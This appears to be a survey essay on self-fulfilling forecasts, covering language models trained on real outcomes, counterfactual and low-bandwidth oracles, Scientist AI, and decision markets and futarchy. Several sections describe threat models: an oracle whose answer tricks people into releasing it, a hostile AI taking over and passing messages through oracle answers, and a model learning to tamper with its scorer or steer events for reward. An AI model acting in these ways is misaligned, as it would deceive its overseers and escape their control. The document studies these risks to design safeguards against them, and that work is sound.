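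Influence can also be legal and useful, as when activist investors buy shares in a troubled company and replace its managers. The collection's closest example of making people more predictable is the introduction of permanent surnames. Surnames helped governments count, tax and conscript their populations, and people often resisted them. The governments wanted control, and no scoring rule rewarded them for accurate predictions.

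Some people try to manipulate a forecast because they care about the event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of failed attempts to push up certain candidates' odds on Polymarket during a US presidential election.

### Language models trained on real outcomes

Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding accurate predictions of real events. They give the model a question and the information available on a certain date, then sample several answers, each ending in a probability. Once the outcome is known, training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

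Most of this work uses events that are already over. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about such events, using the logarithmic rule. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size without this training had an error of 0.211. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web but filtered out anything published after the question's cutoff date. Training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions improved the model's calibration by 30–40%.

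This training gives a model no incentive to influence events, because a forecast can't change an outcome that has already happened. Turtel and colleagues describe outcomes such as elections and court decisions as "independent of the model". That is true of past elections but may not hold once voters read the model's forecasts, and Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate feedback after deployment. For these models, the main risk is the generalisation route.

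*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models to forecast events that had not yet happened. Every evening, the system asked them up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. A day later, it collected the correct answers, scored the forecasts with the quadratic rule and updated the models. Over eight days, accuracy and calibration generally improved. Nothing suggests that anyone outside the project read the forecasts, so the models had little or no influence on events to exploit. The paper's discussion of limitations covers market odds and late results, but not forecasts that change outcomes.

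If people did read them, the details of the training would matter. Both Turtel's and Han's teams sampled four answers to each question, scored all four against the same outcome, and used a method that rewards answers for beating the group's average. Suppose a model gives the answers 85%, 90% and 95% to the question about the bank, and the newspaper prints one of them at random. The expected squared errors are:

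| Answer | Scored on the outcome it would cause | Scored on the shared outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.118 | 0.094 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| 95% | 0.068 | 0.095 |

If each answer is scored on its own outcome, a forecast of 95% does best, and training moves away from the honest forecast. If all the answers are scored on the same outcome, making the bank more predictable raises every score equally, so the honest forecast of 90% does best. Comparing answers within such a group therefore keeps training from rewarding influence on the outcome. This protection would disappear if developers also compared whole versions of the model by their scores on live questions and kept the best, as in population-based training, because a version that made events more predictable would then win.

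Exaggerated forecasts from such models would not prove that the models were steering events. *AlphaBet* (2026) cites Bereket and Leskovec's finding that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a common step in this kind of training, can make a model overconfident about yes-or-no events, even if nobody reads its forecasts.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people read or act on AI forecasts. Market odds have a growing audience, and Gil reports that odds from the prediction market Kalshi will appear in The Weather Channel's app and on its website. Lee and colleagues expect AI to answer many questions that markets don't cover, including personal ones, and to help people trade. They list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges. Han and colleagues let their models look up market odds while searching. If traders rely on AI forecasts, those forecasts may therefore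 reach later models through market prices.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether language models trained on outcomes exploit their influence. Krueger's and Hudson's experiments used small learners in invented environments. A test on a language model would need readers whose reactions the researchers know, such as simulated depositors who follow the bank's formula. An honest model would announce 10%, 60% or 90%, and one that exploited its influence would announce 100%.

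An overconfident model might also forecast 100%, so the researchers would need a case where overconfidence and steering push the forecast in opposite directions, such as the self-defeating coin. The coin's honest forecast is 66.7% and its best-scoring forecast is 64.3%, so steering would move a model's forecast below the honest figure, while overconfidence would move it above. A somewhat stronger reaction to the forecast would widen the gap and make the difference easier to detect.

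## Predicting what would happen if the prediction had no influence

Developers can try to stop a predictor from exploiting its influence by training it so that influencing the outcome never increases its reward. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. They called this a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

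They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would trick people into releasing it, giving the oracle the highest possible reward. An oracle rewarded after people read its answers would give that answer. Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the incentive to answer well.

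### How the counterfactual oracle works

1. A user asks about something measurable, F, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, which it does with a small probability, say 1%. Call this event H.
4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until F is known and then rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule, S(F, o).
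5. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the system switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

P(H) × E[S(F, o) | H] + (1 − P(H)) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the oracle answers, so only the hidden cases matter. In those cases nobody reads o, so it can't affect F. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score in the hidden cases is

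−Var(F | H) − (E[F | H] − o)².

The first part measures how unpredictable F is, which the oracle can no longer change. The second part is highest when o = E[F | H], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A message that tricks people into releasing the oracle would receive no reward if they read it and a poor score if they don't.

The design is most useful for warnings. In the earlier example, a hospital gives extra care only when the forecast risk of death is above 70%, and the best-scoring forecast denies a patient the care he needs. Patients whose forecasts are hidden don't get the extra care, so a counterfactual oracle would forecast this patient's 90% risk of death without it, and the hospital would then treat him. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent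 the predicted harm.

The drawback is that the hospital must leave some patients without a warning so that the oracle has cases to learn from. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

Armstrong's later *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions and included an example of how to word them. In the example, a funder wants to know which of many research projects to support. She commits to funding two projects at random whenever the answer is hidden, and to comparing them after a year. The oracle predicts which project would beat the others most consistently.

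### An accurate answer to a different question

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits were the whole numbers from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from the hidden cases.

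The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the oracle learned to announce 6. Once people read that, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Every published forecast from a fully trained oracle is too low by the same proportion. If users ask about all the companies equally often, the formula gives an average squared error of about 19, or a typical miss of about 4.4.

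Ignoring its own effect makes the forecast safe, but also means it can be wrong once people use it. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An investor who plans to hold the shares needs that number, not the 6. The oracle's answer is like a prognosis under a stated treatment, except that the condition is that nobody reads the answer. The two answers differ less when the forecast has less influence.

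### Learning from hidden answers

The oracle gets little feedback if it learns only from answers that nobody reads. If the device hides 1% of answers, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves more users without an answer. Developers could train the oracle on historical data first and use the hidden answers mainly to keep it up to date.

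*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that the random device helps by choosing the training cases after the oracle has answered, so the oracle's answers can't depend on which ones will be used for training. If the oracle answers well in the training cases, it must therefore answer equally well, by the same standard, in the cases that people read.

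A simpler approach is to train only on forecasts that nobody read before the outcomes were known, as Han's team in effect did when they trained models on questions about the next day. This also keeps influence out of the score, and no user goes without an answer. But, like training on historical data, it can't distinguish a model that accounts for its forecast's influence on readers from one that doesn't. In a laboratory with no readers, both output 6 for the company above, but after release the model that accounts for influence outputs 10.5 while the other still outputs 6.

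Random hiding does distinguish them. The second model treats each prediction as 99% likely to be read, so it outputs about 10.5 for every question, including the hidden ones. When the prediction is hidden, the company earns 6, so the squared error is about 20. Training would correct this model, which would have passed in the laboratory.

### When other oracles are still talking

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people can get the same answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first may predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

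Suppose two firms each have a counterfactual oracle, and investors who can't see one forecast read the other. For the company that would earn 6, each oracle learns that profit when its own forecast is hidden is 4.2 plus 60% of the other oracle's forecast. If the second oracle predicts 6, the first learns to predict 7.8. The second then learns to predict 8.88, and both end up at 10.5, the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes this argument in general form. In the bank example, two such oracles could again settle on any of the three correct forecasts, including a 90% chance of a run.

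The same thing can happen with one oracle if its users rephrase a question and ask again, because the answer to the second version influences the outcome used to score the first answer. One remedy is to hide the answers to all related questions at the same time. Rival firms could do this by using a shared random device to decide when to hide their forecasts, and learning only from cases in which every forecast was hidden. Every forecaster people trust would have to take part.

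### A world without an answer

People who unexpectedly get no answer may not behave as they would if they had never asked. In a hospital that usually has a forecast for every patient, a missing forecast might prompt the staff to take extra care, and the oracle would then underestimate the risk. *Contest* concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users, because it concerns a world they don't live in. The difference in behavior is smaller if answers are hidden often enough that staff have a fixed procedure for it, but they must also be hidden rarely enough for the oracle to be useful.

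Another option is to ask about a world without the oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that people in that world might build one. If the question also rules out building one, the imagined world may be too different from ours to be informative, and nobody can observe it to score the answer. The paper's more promising suggestion is to imagine a simple substitute that gives fixed forecasts. If the substitute always forecasts 10 for the company above, the oracle should announce 10.2. This answer is unique, so the oracle can't choose among fixed points, but the answer depends on how the substitute is designed.

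Holtman hides the answers only in the oracle's internal model of the world. Real users always get an answer, and the oracle predicts what would happen if they had seen a blank screen. But it has no real examples of a blank screen to learn from. Holtman suggests using records of people who got the answer to an unrelated question, which gave them no more information about this one than a blank screen would. That seems reasonable for company profits, but if the records are misleading, there are no real cases with hidden answers to reveal the mistake.

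Some of the questions suggested for the contest could also have exposed users to messages from a hostile AI. One entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict a message that its users would write to themselves a week later if they didn't see its answer. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver its words to people in the world where no takeover had happened. The entrant pointed out a version of this danger in which users pass messages back over many weeks. Readers replied that users could break the chain by not asking for a week whenever the device hides an answer, and that the hostile AI would have to put effort into a world other than its own. The risk mainly affects long answers in free text, since a hostile AI could do much less with a single forecast of a company's profit.

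### The scorer and the learned goal

The derivation assumes that the oracle can't interfere with the system that scores it, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. Commenters on the post about random selection objected that the scorer is a physical machine, so nothing guarantees that it is independent of the oracle. The post proposes storing the forecast in isolation and comparing it with the outcome by a simple calculation, since a subtraction is harder to manipulate than a person. That protects the calculation but not the record of the outcome, as the suspected tampering with the Paris thermometer showed.

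A second reply is that ordinary training doesn't push a model towards tampering, because it adjusts the model only in directions that reduce its error in the current case. But the model might still learn to aim for a good recorded score rather than for the truth. The two goals produce the same behaviour until the model has a chance to falsify the record, so the score can't show which one it has learned. The derivation proves which answer is best for a system that maximises this reward, but not that training will produce such a system.

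The same gap affects how far ahead the oracle plans. A model that optimised its total score over many questions could use its published answers to steer people into asking easier ones, even if this made its current answers slightly worse. Ordinary updates penalise those worse answers whenever they occur in a hidden case, but selecting whole models by their long-run scores would reward the strategy, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Hiding answers therefore has to be combined with a training method that scores each question separately.

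### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts which answers the oracle can give. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, and neither answer is likely to trick anyone into releasing it. More generally, the oracle's designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

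Combining several short answers can defeat the limit. Suppose messages of up to five bits (32 possible answers) are safe, and a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could give five bits each, but the two halves could together form a dangerous message unless users can score the first oracle before they consult the second.

The low-bandwidth oracle gets feedback on every question, which makes it easier to train than the counterfactual one. It can also answer questions that depend on human judgement. A funder can support both the project the oracle names and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

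However, it has no protection against self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose users ask which of the 26 companies will earn the most, and that naming a company raises its profit by 30%. If the oracle names a company that would have earned 20, that company earns 26 and beats the strongest company, which earns 25. Naming any of the top six companies would make the answer correct, so the oracle has no incentive to name the strongest. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. To identify these questions, users need to know something about their own reactions.

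### Predictions as interventions

The language of causal inference makes these designs easier to compare because it distinguishes observing that a forecast was 6 from intervening to make it 6, written do(p = 6). The response function f(p) gives the probability of the event under do(p). The counterfactual oracle instead estimates the outcome under an intervention that hides the forecast. It can learn this from the hidden cases because answers are hidden at random, so those cases resemble the rest. If users hid only the answers they found dull, the oracle would learn only about those cases, which might differ from the others.

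A causal influence diagram draws decisions, events and rewards as points, with arrows from causes to effects. The rule in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. For the newspaper, one path runs from the forecast to the depositors, then to the bank run and the score, so the newspaper may gain by influencing depositors.

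An earlier paper by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin diagram. One half shows the world where people read the answer, and the other shows the world where they don't. The score depends only on the answer and the outcome in the second half, so no path runs from the answer through its readers to the score.

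The rule is only as reliable as the diagram it is applied to. A second oracle that learns from the first one's published answers adds a new path to the score, and so does a scorer that the oracle can influence.

### Cutting one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They let the designer mark some parts of the world, such as a person's preferences, as "delicate", meaning the system shouldn't use them as a means to its goal. Training then rewards the system only for effects on its score that don't pass through the delicate parts. For instance, a recommender system could be scored on the clicks it would have got if users' tastes had developed as they would under some default policy.

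For the company forecast, the delicate part is what investors believe, and the default chosen for those beliefs determines which outcome the predictor forecasts. If the default is that investors read nothing, the best forecast is 6, the same as the counterfactual oracle's. If the default is a published forecast of 10, the best forecast is 10.2. If the default is always the last forecast published, repeated training leads to 10.5.

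This method works without hiding answers, but it needs a causal model of how people react. Mistakes in that model can bring back the incentive the method was meant to remove. Even with a perfect model, the method removes only the incentive to influence people, so a forecast of 6 still raises the company's profit to 7.8.

### Estimating what a forecast does

Anyone who knows how people respond to forecasts can calculate both what would happen if nobody read the forecast and which forecast would be correct once published. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when people's response can be learned from existing records. The paper includes each past forecast as an extra input when predicting the outcome, as researchers do when they estimate a firm's performative power from old records.

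The records may not be enough. Suppose that a counterfactual oracle has always published exactly what each company would have earned unread. The records show that every company earned 30% more than its forecast. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

- Profit is 70% of the unread profit plus 60% of the forecast.
- Any published forecast raises profit by 30%, whatever number it contains.

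If the second explanation is true, the correct forecast for the company that would earn 6 is 7.8. If the first is true, publishing 7.8 leads to a profit of 8.88, and the correct forecast is 10.5. No amount of data of this kind can show which explanation is true.

Random variation or rounding in the forecasts would distinguish the two explanations. If the oracle rounded its forecasts to the nearest 10, companies that would earn 14.9 and 15.1 would get forecasts of 10 and 20. They would then earn about 16.4 and 22.6 under the first explanation, but about 19.4 and 19.6 under the second. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show that the effect can also be recovered if the forecasting model depends on the facts in a more complicated way than the outcome does. All of these methods require a record of the forecasts, which many institutions don't keep.

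A counterfactual oracle produces some of this evidence as a by-product, since comparing cases where the prediction was hidden with cases where it was published shows the average effect of publishing. To learn how people would react to a different number, its owners would also have to vary the numbers they publish.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and has no goals of its own. Users can ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted the answer immediately. A second copy of the system then estimates whether showing people the answer would cause harm, but doesn't change the answer.

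Their warning applies to questions about any imagined world. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. If the system's data imply that B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer is equally valid. A system with hidden aims could then choose the answer that serves them, so they recommend rejecting questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

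*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) relies less on imagining a world without influence. Its predictor learns to answer questions like "what is the probability of y if the system announces q?" The predictor can therefore forecast its own effects, but training never rewards it for causing them, because the training data is fixed. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions based on how their forecasts turned out after release. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training.

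A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to announce. It looks for a fixed point, which is a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking the announcement into account. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria. In the bank example, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement. If 10% and 90% were both fixed points, the scaffold could announce 10% because a run does harm. This choice isn't neutral, but people can audit the criteria behind it.

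When no fixed point exists, they suggest the scaffold announce the forecast with the smallest gap between the announcement and the result. For the hospital patient, that is again 70%, which denies him the extra care. Their proposed guardrail blocks an announcement that makes harm much more likely than announcing nothing would, but it would not block this one, because announcing nothing would also leave him without the extra care. The scaffold would need a further rule that takes his survival into account, or it could announce his 90% risk without the extra care.

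Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and training does not reward such a pattern. The design has not been built, so they have no measurements to support this argument.

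The bound is also limited to harms that require many errors or very large ones, but a single accurate forecast can start a bank run. It doesn't cover interactions between predictors, which led counterfactual oracles to reach fixed points together. And although no version of the predictor learns from its own effects, those effects can enter the data for the next version. If that data includes the forecasts, the next version could in principle separate their influence from everything else, but only if the forecasts varied enough.

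*AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which another program uses the predictions. An AI agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and a control layer allows it only if the predicted risk is low enough. If the predictor forecasts that installing the patch would cause a crash, the layer blocks the patch. The forecast then cannot be checked, because it was about what would happen if the patch were installed.

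## Predictions conditional on the action taken, and decision markets

No single forecast could be correct for the hospital patient who gets extra care only if the forecast risk of death is above 70%. A model could instead give two forecasts, a 10% risk with the extra care and a 90% risk without it. The doctors can then give the care without making either number wrong. These are conditional predictions, which forecast the outcome if the reader takes a certain action. Hudson explains that a forecast affects the outcome through the reader's reaction, so stating the reaction in advance keeps this effect from making the forecast wrong.

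This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the reader's action. If the patient also hears the 90% and gives up eating, the forecast affects his chances whatever the doctors do. Conditional predictions also work poorly in the newspaper and bank example, because the reaction consists of thousands of separate decisions. The newspaper could forecast what will happen to the bank for each possible number of withdrawals, but depositors want to know how many withdrawals there will be.

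### Lying about the action not taken

The hospital sees what happens only under the care it gives, so it can score only one of the two forecasts. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In their example, a reader chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and action 2 does so 25% of the time. The forecaster knows this, and the reader takes whichever action has the better forecast. The forecaster's score comes from the logarithmic rule, applied to the forecast for the action taken:

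| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1 | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | 2 | −0.562 |

The forecaster does better by understating the chance of a good outcome under action 1, but doing so halves the reader's chance of getting one. Nobody can detect the understatement from her record, because her forecast for action 2 was exactly right and action 1 was never tried.

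Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can rule out this kind of manipulation under three conditions:

- There is only one forecaster.
- The reader always takes the action whose forecast she likes best.
- The scoring rule is symmetric, which means that it treats all outcomes alike.

With two outcomes, symmetric strictly proper rules give an honest forecaster a higher expected score when the probabilities are more extreme. She therefore prefers an action that usually fails to one that succeeds half the time, while the person using her forecast prefers the one that succeeds more often.

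Designers can avoid the result by dropping any one of its conditions. Hudson drops the first by scoring several forecasters against each other. Dropping one of the others requires only one forecaster, but the reader must either sometimes take a worse action or reveal what she wants.

### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) drop the second condition in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. In their method, the reader gives every action a nonzero probability, draws one at random, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of drawing that action.

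Suppose the reader takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Dividing the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken cancels these chances out, so her expected score is the sum of what her two forecasts would score if the reader tested both. Honest forecasts score −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If she understates action 1 as 20%, that forecast scores −0.916 instead of −0.693, and her total falls to −1.479. If the reader randomised without the division, lying would still score better. She would expect −0.680 from honesty and −0.598 from the lie, because the reader would test the understated forecast only 10% of the time.

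Chen and colleagues compare the reader to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant never marks. If every question has some chance of being marked, and marks count for more on questions less likely to be chosen, students have a reason to work equally hard on all of them.

They also prove that a decision market can't give strict incentives for honesty unless every action has some chance of being taken. If the reader never takes an action, two forecasters who disagree only about how often it works expect the same score from any given report. A report that is uniquely best for one is therefore uniquely best for the other, and it can't be honest for both. There are rare exceptions for a single forecaster.

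This method sometimes requires the reader to take an action she believes is worse, which in the example lowers her chance of a good outcome from 50% to 47.5%. She can reduce this loss by taking the worse action only one time in 1,000, but she then has to multiply its score by 1,000 when it comes up. Hudson notes that training an AI model this way would take enormous amounts of data, since the model would almost never see the result of an unlikely action. He also doubts that people could commit to taking a very bad action whenever a random draw selects it. A hospital using this method would sometimes have to withhold the extra care from patients it expects to die without it, much as the counterfactual oracle's users have to leave some patients without a warning.

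The decision maker doesn't have to fix each action's probability in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that she can look at the forecasts first and give the worst actions only tiny probabilities, as long as the forecasters expect every action to have some chance of being chosen and expect her to adjust the scores for those probabilities.

### Paying the forecaster in shares

The reader doesn't have to choose at random if she uses a scoring rule that favours the outcomes she wants. For example, under the quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 for the good outcome, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.25 if the reader takes action 1 and 0.0625 if the reader takes action 2, so the forecaster has no reason to understate action 1's chance of success. A bonus of 0.5 would also work here, but not in every case, because the forecaster would then expect the same score from an action that never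 succeeds as from one that succeeds half the time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe all such schemes as selling the forecaster shares in the reader's project. To see how the bonus fits, suppose each share pays $1 if the good outcome happens, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by 50 cents per share. She buys until the price equals the chance of success. If she recommends action 1, she buys one share for 25 cents in total and expects 50 cents back. The reader can infer from how much she buys how likely she thinks success is, and she wants the project to succeed because she owns part of it.

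They prove that such a rule can give the forecaster a strict incentive to name the best action and state its expected value to the reader, but not to reveal anything else about the outcome. A firm could learn the expected profit of its best project in this way, but not how much that profit might vary. When there are only two possible outcomes, the expected value determines the whole forecast, so this limit has no effect.

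This is because a reward for predicting any other detail correctly would also reward choosing an action whose details are easy to predict. Suppose the best action leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a version of the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

Paying in shares also requires the reader to put a value on what happens. She can do this afterward, without rating every possible outcome in advance. But Hudson objects that an outcome may change what she values or stop her from reporting her values honestly. An AI system rewarded according to her rating would then gain by recommending whatever leads to a high rating, even if the outcome would have horrified her beforehand.

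The scheme becomes less attractive with several experts. In general, none of them can be allowed to profit when the project fails, so they cannot bet against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that an expert whose information proves useless still earns something, while a trader in an ordinary prediction market who agrees with the current price expects to earn nothing. To reward useful experts more, they suggest paying according to how much the information seemed likely to be worth before anyone heard it.

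### Decision markets and futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting to compare their options. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each action the organisation could take. Once the organisation has chosen an action, the bets in that action's market stand, and traders in the other markets get their money back. In one of Hanson's examples, described by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014), an aid agency is deciding whether to fund a water purification project. Traders would bet on what the region's death rate would be if the agency funded the project, and the agency could compare the resulting forecast with those for other projects.

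Futarchy is Hanson's name for the use of such markets in government. Elected representatives would vote on how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expect to raise it.

Because the market for the rejected action is voided, a trader can gain by lying about an action, as Othman and Sandholm's forecaster can. In Chen and colleagues' example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Market prices put the chance at two-thirds for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she corrects only the solar price, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar, and she earns an expected 2/9 of a point for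 correcting the solar price. The company then has a 33% chance of a profit instead of the 40% it would have had with wind.

Randomising the decision solves this for traders who care only about the score of their current forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how to run such a market by having traders buy and sell securities instead of submitting forecasts to a scoring rule. The average payoff traders expect is the same under both designs, although the spread of possible payoffs may differ. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision market that combined what several learning agents knew. The agents learned from their scores which action suited each situation, although each had only part of the information.

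### The reason behind a decision

Even if every trader is honest, the price in a decision market may not measure what the decision-maker needs to know. Suppose traders bet on a company's share value, and the bets stand only if the company fires its chief executive. The price then reflects what traders expect the shares to be worth given that the company fires him. The board needs to know what the shares would be worth as a result of firing him, which is their value under do(fire). The two values can differ when the decision is also a sign of something else that affects the shares.

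In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight illustrates this with a chair who may hate the chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share is worth $300 if he stays and $310 if a replacement takes over. Traders think there is a 10% chance that the chair hates him. If she does, she will certainly fire him, and her other attempts to hurt him will take $160 off the share price whoever runs the company. If she doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that she fires him. She therefore fires him 19% of the time, and in more than half of those cases she hates him.

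Traders will price the shares at about $226 if he is fired and $300 if he stays, although firing him adds $10 either way. A chair without a grudge would be wrong to follow these prices, because she knows her own motives and the traders don't.

Conditional forecasts from an AI model can go wrong in the same way. If doctors have usually given extra care to the sickest patients, a model that learns from their records may forecast a higher risk of death with the care than without it.

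Hanson listed the problem among the difficulties in his slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, where he called it "decision selection bias". *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, turned it into a general objection to futarchy, with an example in which the markets lead a country to elect the wrong president. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that a government following such markets would be using evidential decision theory.

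Choosing at random removes this problem too. If a draw decides whether the chief executive is fired, traders learn nothing about the chair's motives from the outcome. The two prices become $294 and $284, and the difference is the $10 that firing him is worth. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* had already compared conditional prices to correlations in observational data.

### When the price makes the decision

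Dynomight argues that the bias can remain even if the organisation promises to follow the market, which stops anyone's private motives from affecting the choice. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds those who bought contracts on the other coin.

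Coin A is the slightly better choice, but coin B's contract is worth more if traders will learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser doesn't flip it and buyers get a refund. An early buyer can therefore pay almost $1 without expecting a loss.

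Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in 2025 and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. The prices were right by the close and the decision was sound, but the early prices would have misled anyone who used them for advice.

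Dynomight then described a version in which the prices can still be wrong at the close. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. Each is equally likely to come first, so a trader who pays x for a B contract breaks even when

x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x),

which makes x about 74 cents. If the market closes before the truth is out, the organiser flips B. That costs only one percentage point here, but the mistake can be much larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, and the organiser would still choose it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

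One commenter on Dynomight's post defended decision markets by arguing that traders overpay only for contracts that probably won't take effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that scans will show that amputating a patient's leg is the best treatment for his cancer. Traders can safely bid up the amputation contract, since they will get their money back unless the scans support it. If the operation starts to look likely without that support, they will sell. This argument holds if the scans are certain to arrive before the decision, as in Bailey's trial. If the decision might come first, traders will accept some risk of being stuck with a bad contract in exchange for the chance of a refund, and the wrong option can win.

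Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix the problem, as long as bets are cancelled whenever the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about everything that will happen if the bet stands but disagree about what would happen if it were cancelled. They will then pay the same for the contract under any payout rule, even though they have different beliefs about the coin. The argument is similar to Chen and colleagues' proof that forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an action that the reader never takes.

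### Hanson's remedies

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give biased prices, but he calls the flaw minor because it requires events to happen in a certain order. Traders set a price, new information comes out, and then someone makes the decision using it. He proposes several ways to break this sequence:

- Let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market.
- Announce when the decision will happen, and base it on prices from a short period just before.
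- If the timing is uncertain, hold a market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option.

In the CEO example, a chair who could trade, or who convinced traders that she had no grudge, would move the prices to $310 and $300. In the coin example, if the truth about coin B is sure to come out, waiting for it gives an 84% chance of heads, which is better than flipping either coin now.

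These remedies work only if insiders are willing to reveal what they know, and a chair with a grudge has a strong reason not to. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* argues that the bias seldom changes which option looks better. In his diagram, the truth may lie anywhere inside an oval, and the market gives the wrong advice for one shape of oval but rarely for others. This is somewhat reassuring, but real decisions may not fit the shapes he draws.

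He also suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A reader objected that the market would have to count only the random rejections, and the arithmetic supports this. If traders think a proposal would have an even chance of acceptance without the random draw, only about 5% of the total chance of rejection comes from the draw, so the price given rejection would mostly reflect ordinary rejections and whatever caused them. If traders could bet on only the random rejections, the price would be unbiased, but they would get their money back most of the time and might not bother to bet.

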